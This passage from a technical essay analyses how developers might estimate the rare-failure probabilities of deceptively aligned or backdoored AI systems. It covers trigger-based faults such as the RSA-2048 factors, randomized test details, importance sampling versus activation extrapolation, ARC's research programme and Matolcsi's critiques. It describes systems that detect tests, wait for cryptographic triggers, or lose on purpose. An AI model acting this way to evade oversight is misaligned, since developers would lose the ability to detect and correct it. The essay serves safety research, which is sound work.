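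Even with realistic tools, a replay uses only past tasks. A replay in August 2026 could not have included the factors of RSA-260, which nobody published until September. A replay also can't include news from after the sampling date, requests involving a product that doesn't exist yet, or the tricks that attackers will develop once they have the new model. The ChatGPT study also left out business customers, temporary chats and programs that call the model directly. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the bias, which would help with rare failures. They acknowledge that even this would not be enough for a danger that comes with a new ability if the old conversations don't bring it out.

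### Distributions wide enough to include the future

Wu and Hilton suggest testing for deceptive alignment with a distribution P that is "wide enough" to give some probability, however small, to every input the system could receive in deployment. The developer would then estimate the failure probability over P. Since P covers every possible input, u is zero, and all of the difficulty is in R and P(F).

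A test distribution can be wide and still realistic. Suppose that half of the test inputs come from recent traffic and half from a wide distribution W. Every input then has at least half the probability it had under recent traffic alone, so no density ratio of deployment to test more than doubles. In general, an equal mixture of k distributions makes these ratios at most k times as large as they would be under whichever of the k fits deployment best. A developer with a hundred guesses about the future can include them all, and the ratios will be at most 100 times those under the best guess.

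Which inputs W favors matters more than how many it covers, as fault B shows. Random 40-digit reference numbers cover every possible trigger for this fault, and adding letters would only make the trigger less probable. A tester who worries that a software update might stamp the same number on every message can do better by guessing that number. Suppose the tester uses 1% of the tests to try a thousand numbers that programmers often use as placeholders, such as 40 zeros. If the trigger is among them, each test has a one in 100,000 chance of setting off the fault, and a million tests will almost certainly expose it.

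The first suggestion in the Alignment Research Center's essay on tail risk is to add noise to the training inputs, which requires no such guess. Suppose a document of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) would cause a catastrophe and differs from a training document in five of them. If the noise replaces each token with probability 1%, choosing at random from a vocabulary of about 48,000, it turns the training document into the catastrophic one with probability of about 10⁻³⁸. More noise eventually produces the uniform distribution, in which every string of 1,000 tokens is equally likely. This distribution includes every catastrophic input of that length, but gives each document a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶⁸⁴.

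Nearly all of those strings are gibberish, so most of the failures in P(F) may be responses to gibberish too. The essay concedes that these inputs could be highly unrealistic and make up a small fraction of the catastrophic inputs that matter in practice. It still suggests that making a system safer on random inputs might make it somewhat safer on real ones. That seems plausible for accidental faults, but a deceptively aligned system could easily recognize gibberish as a test.

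A generator can produce more realistic inputs. Red teams already use AI systems to modify training examples or write new ones, and any such procedure takes random numbers z and turns them into an input G(z). The failure probability is then

Pr[C(M(G(z))) = 1],

which treats the generator as one more stage in front of the model. Eric, in *ARC progress update*, a post about the group's research in 2025, uses this step to justify working with uniformly random inputs in theory: a generative model can turn them into pictures of animals or anything else. Wu and Hilton's own experiments did not go this far. They chose each token independently, which produces strings of English words but not English sentences, and they name a generative model as a way to get beyond this limitation.

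A language model used as a generator gives every string a positive probability, but small mismatches with deployment multiply over a long prompt. If the generator gives each token of a 500-token prompt 90% of its deployment probability, the density ratio for the whole prompt is 1/0.9⁵⁰⁰, or about 10²³. This ratio overstates the problem for a trigger that involves only a few of the tokens, because mismatches in the rest of the prompt then don't matter. It is closer to the truth for a system that examines the whole prompt for signs that it is being tested.

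### The price of randomized details

Hilton's proposal to randomize uncertain details, such as the president's name in 2032, relies on some combination convincing the model, but the testers don't need to know which one.

Suppose a document has five such details, the system checks all of them, and each guess convinces it once in 1,000 attempts, independently of the others. The chance that all five succeed is

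(10⁻³)⁵ = 10⁻¹⁵.

In 2032, real documents will get all five right every time, so the density ratio is 10¹⁵. Let f be the failure rate on convincing documents. If the system behaves well on all the others, the failure probability testers can try to measure is P(F) = 10⁻¹⁵·f. To show that f is below 1%, they need to show that P(F) is below 10⁻¹⁷. By the rule of three, random testing would take 3 × 10¹⁷ runs without a failure, or about 9,500 years at a million runs a second.

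The result depends strongly on how many details there are and how well the testers can guess them.

| Details the system checks | Chance that each guess convinces it | Density ratio | P(F) that would show f < 1% | Random tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 20 | 8,000 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million |
| 5 | 1 in 20 | 3.2 million | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 960 million |
| 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 10¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
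| 20 | 1 in 20 | 10²⁶ | 10⁻²⁸ | 3 × 10²⁸ |

Good forecasting therefore helps a great deal. Testers with a shortlist of 20 plausible presidents, and equally good shortlists for the other four details, could succeed by brute force where testers with lists of a thousand names could not. A failure rate of 1% is also a modest goal. To limit a billion uses in 2032 to one expected failure, testers would have to show that f is below 10⁻⁹, which lowers every figure in the fourth column by another factor of ten million.

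This assumes that the testers know which details to randomize. A listener at Hilton's talk doubted that they would, arguing that nobody looking at human origins would have predicted that people would like ice cream, least of all that they would like it frozen. The president's name is an obvious detail to randomize in a newspaper article. But if the system checks for some feature of 2032 that has no counterpart today, every document in the distribution will lack that feature, even with the names randomized.

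### Distributions that nobody can sample from

For cryptographic triggers, Hilton suggests describing the distribution by a condition, such as hashing to a long string of zeros, instead of listing its members. Such a distribution can be made from any ordinary one by keeping only the inputs that meet the condition and scaling up their probabilities to add up to 1. If one random text in 10¹⁵⁴ meets the condition, each remaining text becomes 10¹⁵⁴ times as likely.

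The same method works for RSA-2048. Suppose P chooses at random between the number's two prime factors. If deployment inputs later contain one of the factors, the density ratio is at most 2, compared with about 10³⁰⁸ if P chose a random string of digits. The ratio is small because the testers have described exactly the inputs they are worried about, so P doesn't spread probability over other strings.

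But they cannot sample from this distribution without factoring the number, so testing will never reveal the failure probability, even though it exists. Only a procedure that works from the description of the distribution and the model's internals could estimate it, and Hilton offers this as a possibility, not as something anyone has done. In a footnote, Eric requires ARC's plan to allow distributions that are computationally intractable to sample from. Otherwise, developers could not train away a system's response to the factors before somebody finds them.

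The testers also need a condition that they can state exactly. They can check a factor by division, but nobody has a comparable formula for identifying convincing news from 2032. They must also choose the right puzzle. A mixture of a million well-known puzzles would raise the density ratio only to about two million, which is small for this problem. But a deceptively aligned system could use an obscure puzzle, or invent one and store it in its weights, where the testers might not find it.

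### Letting an attacker choose the distribution

Instead of trying to list every worrying distribution in advance, developers could let an attacker search for one. This is the starting point of the alignment plan that Eric describes. One process adjusts P to make the failure probability as high as possible, while another adjusts the model to make it as low as possible:

minimize over M the maximum over P of Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where x ~ P.

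The failure probability over a distribution is an average over its inputs, so it cannot exceed the failure probability on the worst one. The most damaging distribution therefore puts all its probability on a single failing input, and an attacker who could find that input would have no use for a wider distribution. Distributions help when the attacker can only narrow the search for a failing input. For example, someone who suspects that the system responds to news from 2032 can propose Hilton's randomized documents without knowing which of them would cause a failure. Ordinary adversarial training can use these documents only if a sampled one causes a failure. With a good enough estimate of the failure probability, training could reduce that probability even if no sampled document caused a failure.

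The attacker chose P to make the system fail, so P may look nothing like real use, and the failure probability measured in this contest is not a forecast for deployment. If training ends with no proposed distribution having a failure probability above ε, then Q(F) is at most R·ε plus the uncovered mass, where R and the uncovered mass are those of the proposal closest to deployment. Even a tiny ε offers no protection against failures in situations that every proposal missed.

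Eric calls the scheme a fine place to start but not a complete plan, mainly for two reasons. A system smarter than the catastrophe detector could learn to fool it, and random sampling is far too slow to produce the estimates. ARC's work in 2025 focused on the second problem.

### Telling deliberate failures from accidents

Even an exact estimate could be hard to interpret. In the five-detail example, a system that always acts badly when the document convinces it fails with probability 10⁻¹⁵, and one that does so 1% of the time fails with probability 10⁻¹⁷. If a harmless system also sets off the catastrophe detector by accident on one input in 10¹⁰, the second system's deliberate failures would add one part in ten million to the total. Testers would have to know the accident rate to seven digits to notice them.

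Wide distributions make this worse because they include many strange inputs. The Alignment Research Center essay points out that if the detector is an AI system, some outputs might confuse it the way altered photographs can confuse image classifiers. If harmless systems produced such outputs more often than deceptive systems made mistakes, the estimate would not separate the two. Wu and Hilton therefore add in a footnote that their test needs a definition of catastrophe so demanding that a model could not meet it "by accident."

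A demanding definition also means that a less precise estimate is enough. This fits Xu's argument that a deceptive system will fail far more often than a harmless one because it will occasionally mistake a test for real use. Suppose the deceptive system fails with probability 10⁻¹⁷ and the harmless system with probability 10⁻⁴⁰. An estimate that was wrong by a factor of a billion in either direction would still separate them. The detector need not be reliable either, as long as it has some chance of catching each kind of catastrophe. If it caught only one in 1,000, the deceptive system's measured probability would fall to 10⁻²⁰, still far above the harmless system's.

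How often would a deceptive system make this mistake? Suppose it considers a test and real use equally likely before it reads an input, and acts only when it puts the remaining chance of a test at η or less. If its beliefs are accurate, Bayes' rule says that each input on which it acts is at most η/(1 − η) times as probable under P as under Q, and therefore

P(F) ≤ Q(F)·η/(1 − η).

A system that waits to misbehave until it sees only a one in a trillion chance that it is being tested would fail in testing at most about a trillionth as often as in deployment. Its caution therefore sets the density ratio. But a cautious system passes up real opportunities to misbehave, and its developers may replace it while it waits. Its beliefs may also be less accurate than it thinks. Ord and colleagues warn that a tiny calculated probability is only as good as the calculation, and this applies to an AI system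 that has convinced itself it is not in a test.

The weaker half of Xu's argument is the claim that catastrophic actions are too complicated to take by accident. This is convincing for a system that produces outputs at random, but a capable assistant that misunderstands a request competently carries out the wrong task. If a user described a dangerous design to avoid and the assistant thought it was supposed to improve the design, the result could be both complicated and catastrophic, without any hidden aim. The probability of such misreadings could be much higher than 10⁻⁴⁰, especially on noisy or garbled inputs. They would still be worth fixing, but because of them, a high estimated probability of catastrophe would be poor evidence of deception. A stricter definition of catastrophe, such as one that counts only outputs in which the system also tries to hide what it is doing, would exclude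 many of these misreadings, but also some of the catastrophes that the developer wants to prevent.

### Whether anyone can write such distributions

A former ARC researcher who worked on this agenda doubts that attackers could supply the distributions it needs. It seems very hard to him to describe a complex distribution in which every sample is realistic, and harder still to predict that a system might misbehave somewhere on it without being able to point to an input that would cause this. As Hilton noted, all adversarial training has this difficulty, but in ordinary adversarial training one can at least learn from the failures found. An attacker who proposes a distribution and gets back an estimate of 10⁻¹⁷ must trust that estimate to know whether the distribution was any good.

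The former researcher also worries about that trust. Training a model to lower the estimate could make the model safer, or could change it in some way the estimate doesn't capture. Even a small blind spot could grow during this training. A developer can avoid the problem by using the estimate only to check a finished model, but then has to decide what to do if the model fails.

He objects that, in the RSA-2048 case, the training signal would be lost in noise. On random strings of digits, the system's plan to act on the factors adds only about 10⁻³⁰⁸ to the estimate. If any other kind of failure contributes 10⁻⁵⁰, the plan accounts for one part in 10²⁵⁸ of the total, so removing it would make no visible difference. Training on the logarithm of the probability, which turns 10⁻³⁰⁸ into an ordinary number, would help only if no other failures remained. Distributions defined by a condition would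 answer the objection, since the factors would no longer be improbable, but they depend on an estimation method that does not exist yet.

ARC accepts part of this criticism. It says in the essay that its ideas for wider distributions will not detect every instance of deceptive alignment, because there are inputs that testers don't know of or can't make. For such cases, ARC hopes to understand the input distribution "as well as the AI system". If the system has inferred that an event will occur in 2032, the estimate should draw on the same knowledge and give the event the same probability as the system does.

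This would remove the need to guess five details at random, because the system's own forecast would supply them or at least narrow them down. But the testers would have to get the forecast from a system that has strong reason to hide it. ARC calls this problem eliciting latent knowledge and has worked on it for years without finding a general solution. The former researcher sees little connection between this problem and estimates over a distribution of inputs. He argues that the forecast that matters arises while the system is planning, and that the testers need a way to read it there.

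## Estimating failure from the model's internals

A developer who defines a very wide test distribution, or one that nobody can sample from, still has to estimate the probability of failure over it. Importance sampling can estimate much smaller probabilities than random testing can, but it has to find failing inputs. ARC prefers activation extrapolation because it doesn't need to find any, even though it has performed worse so far.

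### Estimates with and without a failing input

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution H that favors failures and corrects for the bias afterward. Let fail(x) be 1 if the system fails on input x and 0 otherwise. Then

Pr[failure] = Σ P(x)·fail(x) = Σ H(x)·[P(x)/H(x)]·fail(x),

so a tester can draw from H, give each failing input the weight P(x)/H(x), and average over all the draws.

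For fault A, suppose a tester suspects the right seven-digit ending and sets H so that half the draws have it. About 50 of 100 draws then cause a failure, each with a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁷, and the average is 10⁻⁷. The tester gets the correct probability from 100 tests instead of tens of millions.

For fault B, a tester who doesn't know the 40-digit number cannot build such an H. Every draw gives fail(x) = 0, so the estimate is zero whatever the weights are. Wu and Hilton conclude that importance sampling is at least as hard as a red team's search. Any red-teaming method becomes an importance sampling method if the tester can calculate the weights.

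Activation extrapolation can estimate a network's probability of failure even if none of the inputs tested causes a failure. The developer runs the network on ordinary inputs and records its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. The developer then fits a distribution to the activations and calculates how much of that distribution lies where the network would fail.

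Eric gives a simple example of why this could work. Suppose a developer learns from a system's internals that the catastrophe detector fires only when three independent conditions hold together, and that each holds for one input in a million. The failure probability is then

(10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Sampling a few million inputs is enough to measure how often each condition holds. Direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs, or about 32,000 years at a million inputs per second.

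This answer assumes that the conditions are independent. If the second and third always hold when the first does, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. The probability is zero if any two of them exclude each other. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) treats quantities as independent until some structure in the system gives a reason not to, and then revises the estimate. This rule is called the presumption of independence, and ARC's essay on tail risk traces many of its methods to a 2022 paper on it, *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*.

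Sometimes the presumption gives a good estimate when search fails. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is 256 bits long. Importance sampling would return zero for any particular hash, because no search could find an input that produces it. But if the output behaves like a random string, each value has a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷, and a tester can calculate this without running the model.

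The estimate of 10⁻⁷⁷ is a best guess, not a measured frequency. If P covers only a million texts, the true probability of a given hash is either zero or at least one in a million, and it is almost certainly zero. The estimate is right on average over all possible hashes, but the tester can't use it to identify which hashes the texts in P would produce.

### Wu and Hilton's experiment

Wu and Hilton tested both approaches on three small language models, with 1, 2 and 4 layers, trained on web text and Python code. They estimated how likely each model was to rank a chosen target token first as the next token. This event stands in for a catastrophe because it is easy to check and can be extremely rare.

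They used eight input distributions, each of which chose every token independently:

- hexadecimal strings
- capitalized words from Python code
- Python tokens ending with a colon
- Python tokens starting with "if"
- "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation
- English words
- Spanish tokens
- lists such as "A for American R for Return", in which the initials spell out ARCTHEORY

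To measure the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Two of the hexadecimal cases had fewer than 256 such tokens, so they used all of them. The rarest targets came up only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so their measured probabilities are rough.

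Each method had a budget of about 2¹⁶ runs of the model, or 65,536, in which most of the targets would never appear by chance. Two of the four methods use importance sampling:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) draws 256 inputs at a time. For each position, it uses gradients to estimate how much every possible token would raise the target's logit, the score that decides the target's rank. It makes the helpful tokens more likely, in proportion to exp(score/T), where T is a constant that controls how strongly to favor them. It then draws another batch from the new distribution. After 256 batches, it averages the reweighted results.
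- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through the inputs. At each step it picks one position, uses the gradient there to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to P(x)·exp(logit/T). It discards the first third of the walk and reweights the rest. Unlike ITGIS, it can favor combinations of tokens, such as two matching tokens at the end.

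The other two use activation extrapolation:

- Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the model's last activations, a list of 512 numbers, for 65,536 ordinary inputs. It rescales them to remove correlations and finds the shortest change from the average that would put the target first. It splits each list into a part along this direction and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder. This gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the estimate is the share that put the target first. A sorting trick makes it unnecessary to go through them one by one.
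- Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) measures how far the target's logit falls short of the highest one on each input. It fits roughly a bell curve to these gaps and reads off the chance that the gap closes. Wu and Hilton included it as a simple baseline.

QLD's recombination helps most when both parts contribute equally to the rare event. Wu and Hilton calculate that, for bell-shaped distributions, an event with probability p then takes about p^(−1/2) samples, or roughly 32,000 for a probability of 10⁻⁹. If one part contributes twice as much as the other, it takes about p^(−5/9), or 100,000. If only one part contributes, it takes a billion, the same as random sampling.

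Wu and Hilton scored an estimate e of a true probability p by a version of the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/e − ln(p/e) − 1.

The loss depends only on the ratio between the estimate and the true probability, so a tenfold error counts equally at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. It penalizes underestimates more heavily, at 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero would have infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first passed each method's outputs through a fitted curve. The table gives average losses over the eight distributions, and its first row, the best constant guess, represents random sampling.

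| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best at every model size. MHIS overtook ITGIS on the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there. The gap between QLD and the best method doubled between the 1-layer and 4-layer models, though three tiny models are too few to establish a trend. Results also varied by distribution, with QLD outperforming MHIS on Spanish text at every size.

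When Wu and Hilton ran QLD with far more samples than its budget allowed, it improved for a while and then leveled off, still performing worse than importance sampling. They attribute this to QLD's assumption that the two parts are independent, which more samples can't correct.

The fitted curve also makes all the methods look more usable than they would be in practice. For each target, Wu and Hilton fitted the curve to the true probabilities of the other targets in the same group. A developer worried about an unprecedented catastrophe has no such set of equally rare events with known probabilities. The experiment covered only single tokens, which a developer could block with a filter.

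Wu and Hilton still favor activation extrapolation because developers could use its estimate to reduce a danger that nobody has triggered. If the estimate varies smoothly with the model's weights, training can adjust the weights to lower it. Doing the same with importance sampling amounts to ordinary adversarial training, since the failing inputs become the training data. Matolcsi calls the paper cool but points out that it is a negative result for ARC's own methods.

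### Competing with sampling

In 2025, ARC took up a more concrete goal, to do at least as well as random sampling by reasoning from a network's structure. It calls the underlying conjecture the matching sampling principle. Roughly, the conjecture is that every type of network has an estimator that

- receives the network's weights and some advice about their structure, which may be about as long as the weights themselves;
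- takes no longer than running the network on n random inputs;
- has an average squared error no larger than sampling n inputs would give;
- is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its answer from the structure of the network instead of generalizing from examples.

Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. A sampling method would estimate that it nearly always outputs 1. According to Eric, a mechanistic estimator with no structural reason to link those inputs to the others would count them as a hundred known cases and leave its estimate for the rest unchanged. This caution is appropriate for inputs that were never sampled.

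The argument for the principle is that if a network's average output differs from a simple prediction by more than chance can explain, something in the network's structure must be responsible, and short advice could identify it. Smaller differences may be due to chance. In Eric's example, only the first 10 bits of the input affect the output, and 49% of the 1,024 combinations happen to give a 1. The advice can then specify which bits matter, and the estimator can compute the output for each combination.

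The advice is especially important for hidden triggers. In the version ARC hopes to use, a second process runs alongside training and updates the advice as the weights change. Eric argues that the estimator need not verify the advice. If training tried many random networks and kept an unusual one, the second process could record this even without a short proof. Such a record might expose the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, which depend on tampering during training. But it would not help the bank in their example, because the company that trained the classifier has no reason to give honest advice.

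Matching sampling's squared error is also a weak standard when failures are very rare. For a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁸, an estimator that always outputs zero has a squared error of 10⁻³⁶, which is smaller than the average squared error of sampling with any feasible number of tests. ARC is therefore relying on more than the principle. Eric expects that a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling on every network would do much better on trained ones, because they have more structure to exploit.

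### Random networks and a 432-parameter model

The best results so far are for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that repeatedly multiply a list of numbers by a table of weights and apply a fixed function to each result. (This is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu of the language model experiment.) They gave the networks random weights and estimated each network's average output over inputs drawn from a normal distribution.

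Their method, cumulant propagation, never runs the network on an input. It passes a statistical summary through it instead. Cumulants are the numbers in that summary. The first-order ones are averages, the second-order ones are variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a bell-shaped distribution. The method works as follows:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly.
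2. At each table of weights, calculate how the multiplication changes the cumulants.
3. At each fixed function, approximate the new cumulants with a series, keeping terms only up to a chosen order.
4. At the output, read off the average.

Keeping higher orders makes the answer more accurate but takes more computation. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and polynomial functions, their best version reaches a given small error faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes needing less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

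The method's advantage over sampling grew for rare events. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with about as much computation as N samples, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, without finding a failing input. For example, with the computation needed for a million random tests, it might estimate a probability of 10⁻⁸, while the tests themselves would almost certainly show no event. However, the method often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers had not tuned it for the hardware.

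The method can fail if training makes the neglected higher-order terms important. ARC's essay on tail risk gives a small example of how summarizing one layer at a time can go wrong. The first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input and passes on both the input and the answer. The second layer computes the same function again and outputs 1 if the answers agree, which they always do. A method that can't analyze the function treats the two answers as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance that the output is 1. ARC expects such methods to need advice that points out these connections in trained networks.

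The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *AlgZoo* shows how hard it is to estimate failure from a model's internals, even for tiny networks. The collection includes networks trained to find the second-largest number in a list. The smallest has 10 parameters and compares two numbers. ARC derived from its weights that it errs only when the numbers are almost equal, about once in 13,000 inputs, which closely matches the measured error rate. For a network with 32 parameters, ARC's method roughly matched sampling.

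The network with 432 parameters reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what several of its 16 internal units do, such as tracking the largest number so far, but most of the rest are too densely connected for the same approach. ARC says matching random sampling on this network would be "a major research breakthrough". The network fails nearly 5% of the time, so anyone can measure its failure rate in seconds by running it.

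### ARC's plans in 2026

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the matching sampling principle as the source of many concrete technical problems over about the previous 15 months. To improve its algorithms for random networks, the center has also started a public contest with AIcrowd, a company that hosts such challenges.

Paul Christiano has since returned to lead ARC, and Hilton remains as vice president of research. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations of how networks behave in training, use them to predict behavior elsewhere, and train against those predictions. The plan assumes that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he puts at less than even odds.

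Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If ARC's plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. He calls the plan the most promising single backup in case more conventional methods stop working. His odds seem fair for a research program that cannot yet handle a 432-parameter network, so no developer should count on estimating failure from a model's internals for a release decision soon.

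### A correct estimate of 10⁻³⁰⁸

Even if the program succeeds and a developer can estimate any failure probability accurately, the system that waits for the factors of RSA-2048 still has a failure probability of about 10⁻³⁰⁸ on random strings of digits, which doesn't bound the risk in deployment.

The developer needs a different number. Let B be the set of inputs that pass the system's check, in this case by dividing RSA-2048. Then

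P(F) = P(B)·P(F | B) + P(not B)·P(F | not B),

where P(F | B) is the failure probability among inputs that pass. For this system P(B) is 10⁻³⁰⁸ and P(F | B) is 1. When somebody publishes the factors, P(B) gives way to a much larger Q(B), but the system still fails on every input that passes. A developer who knew that P(F | B) was 1 would have all the warning needed.

An estimator might supply this number by exposing the branch. To get 10⁻³⁰⁸ by reasoning instead of luck, it would have to represent both the check and the failure that follows, and the developer could look for terms whose first factor is tiny and whose second is large. Many of these terms would be meaningless, because any single failing input is a set on which the system always fails, so the developer would have to look for conditions that the network actually computes. ARC's explanations may also be as large as the network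 and just as unreadable to people, so this search would need its own algorithm. And a system that computes its decision only after it receives the factors might contain no such branch beforehand.

A developer who can locate the check can also make it pass artificially by setting the activations to the values a successful division would produce. Running the rest of the network then reveals what the model would do, without anyone having to factor a number. Wu and Hilton mention a similar existing technique, latent adversarial training, which searches for harmful changes to activations instead of harmful inputs.

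But the artificial state may be one that no real input produces. A system that performed the division twice could detect that the results disagreed, much as the second layer in ARC's example compares two answers. The method can also flag a trigger that doesn't exist, such as a text whose hash is all zeros. A developer can tolerate some such false alarms, because removing a response to an impossible input has little downside.

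### Knowing as much as the AI system

ARC hopes to understand the inputs as well as the system does, and doing so would change P. Suppose a system assigns a 50% probability to seeing the factors of RSA-2048 during its deployment. An estimate based on the same forecast would put the probability of catastrophe at about one half instead of 10⁻³⁰⁸.

ARC also uses this standard to answer an objection from complexity theory. Accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary efficient program is at least NP-hard (as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast solution), so no general-purpose estimator is likely to be accurate on every network. ARC replies that an estimate only needs to be good enough to detect a system that fails deliberately, and explains this using a problem called 3-SAT.

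A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each naming up to three true-or-false variables and the value it wants for each. An assignment of values satisfies the formula if every clause gets at least one of its wishes. A random assignment satisfies a clause with three different variables with probability 7/8. If the clauses were independent, it would satisfy a formula with C clauses with probability

(7/8)^C.

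One of ARC's examples has three clauses and five variables. The formula gives 67%, while the true figure is 62.5% (20 of 32 assignments).

Suppose that a system acts catastrophically on any input that satisfies a formula with 100 variables and 1,000 clauses. The estimated probability of catastrophe is about 10⁻⁵⁸. There are only about 10³⁰ possible assignments, so a random formula of this size almost certainly has no solution, which would make the system harmless. But somebody could have chosen a secret assignment and then written 1,000 clauses that it satisfies. At least one input would then trigger the catastrophe, so the true probability would be at least about 10⁻³⁰, which is 10²⁸ times the estimate. It may be infeasible to tell from the formula alone whether somebody did this.

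However, whoever built the formula knew about the secret assignment. ARC argues that if training selected a dangerous formula, the information about how it was selected was present in the training process. An estimator could therefore start by treating the network as random and take in the same information at each step of training, which would reveal that the formula had a built-in solution. ARC does not claim to have such an estimator. The argument shows only that the information existed somewhere in a process that was feasible to run. The riskier of Christiano's two bets is that a second process can collect and use that information with a similar amount of computation.

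### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi accepts part of this standard but thinks it makes the estimates much less useful. He imagines a system that misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. If each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts and the three are independent, the probability of all three is 8 × 10⁻¹². But people who write unkind prompts may also tend to write untrue ones. If the three properties always occurred together, the probability would be 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The correlation depends on the people writing the prompts, so studying the network may not reveal it.

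According to Matolcsi, ARC replies that if the network has learned the correlation, the estimate should include it, and otherwise the estimate need not contain information the network lacks. He finds this reasonable for detecting a plot. But it doesn't help much in predicting ordinary misbehavior, because a system usually hasn't learned how often users will provoke such behavior.

Matolcsi also doubts that the standard has a clear meaning. His example is the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random English words, writes at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in countless unlikely ways, and if the system can search the web, the chance also depends on what it finds there. ARC usually responds that the estimate must be only as good as what the model, or the training procedure, "knows". Matolcsi tried for a year at ARC to understand what this means for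 such a question and says he still cannot explain it.

The standard is clearer for a scheming system that explicitly represents the probability of its signal, but reading that probability again raises the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Matolcsi compares it to finding out what color the system believes a ball is when it won't reveal this.

ARC has since partly answered these points. In a comment on Matolcsi's series, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote that its answers to most of his questions were much clearer in 2026 than in 2025, and at least bolder. To handle correlations in the world, Christiano now separates two tasks: ordinary machine learning would produce hypotheses about what inputs are like, and mechanistic analysis would work out how the system behaves if those hypotheses are true. This rightly makes the correlation between unkind and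 untrue prompts part of the model of the inputs, but the final estimate can then be no better than a learned forecast of future inputs.

Christiano proposes handling hidden beliefs by asking about consequences instead. If a chess program sometimes loses on purpose, the estimator would give a lower chance of winning in those games, because the explanation has to include whatever makes trying lead to victory. Its output would never include the fact that the program isn't trying. For a possible takeover, the developer would estimate the probability that an investigation would find something horribly wrong, which should rise sharply when the system begins its attempt. Christiano concedes that this method misses a takeover that no investigation would uncover.

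His answer removes the need to read a plan directly, and it seems the most promising response to Matolcsi's third objection. It still requires an estimator that can trace a plan's effects through a large trained network, which nobody has built. Even the full standard would cover only dangers that the system predicts or that its training somehow encoded. If a software update happened to stamp fault B's number on every message, neither the system nor its developer would have predicted it, and an estimate based on all the information in the system would still be about 10⁻⁴⁰.

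## Bounds that do not depend on a test distribution

Every estimate so far starts from a sampling distribution, however wide. Some guarantees hold for inputs from any source, including inputs that no test could have produced. To get such a guarantee, the developer has to let the system refuse some inputs, keep a person available to help it, or state exactly what counts as a catastrophe.

### Refusing some inputs

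The most cautious policy is to answer only inputs that have already passed a test. In the example with 40-digit reference numbers, this policy would prevent fault B. But after a million tests, a new random number has only a 10⁻³⁴ chance of matching a tested one, so the system would refuse virtually every input. A developer could instead refuse only inputs that look different from the tested ones. This filter would stop a reference number containing a letter, but fault B's trigger is an ordinary 40-digit number and would pass.

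Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove that a learner can do better than either policy. (Shafi Goldwasser also worked on the backdoor theorems, with a different group.) Their learner receives n inputs from P with correct labels, and n unlabeled inputs from Q, which can be any distribution. It produces a classifier and a set of inputs that it is willing to classify. With probability at least 1 − δ,

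- at most 2ε of the inputs from Q are both accepted and misclassified, and
- at most ε of the inputs from P are refused,

where ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

Here d is the VC dimension of a class of possible labeling rules, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. The theorem assumes that the correct rule belongs to a known class with a limited VC dimension and is the same in training and in use. It does not require P and Q to resemble each other.

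The algorithm, called Rejectron, has three steps:

1. Train a classifier that fits the labeled examples.
2. Look for a rival rule in the class that also fits them, but disagrees with the classifier on more than a chosen fraction of the unlabeled batch.
3. Refuse every input on which the two disagree, and repeat until no such rival remains.

This works because the correct rule is one of the possible rivals. If the classifier were wrong about too many of the accepted inputs in the batch, the correct rule would label those inputs differently, and the search would continue.

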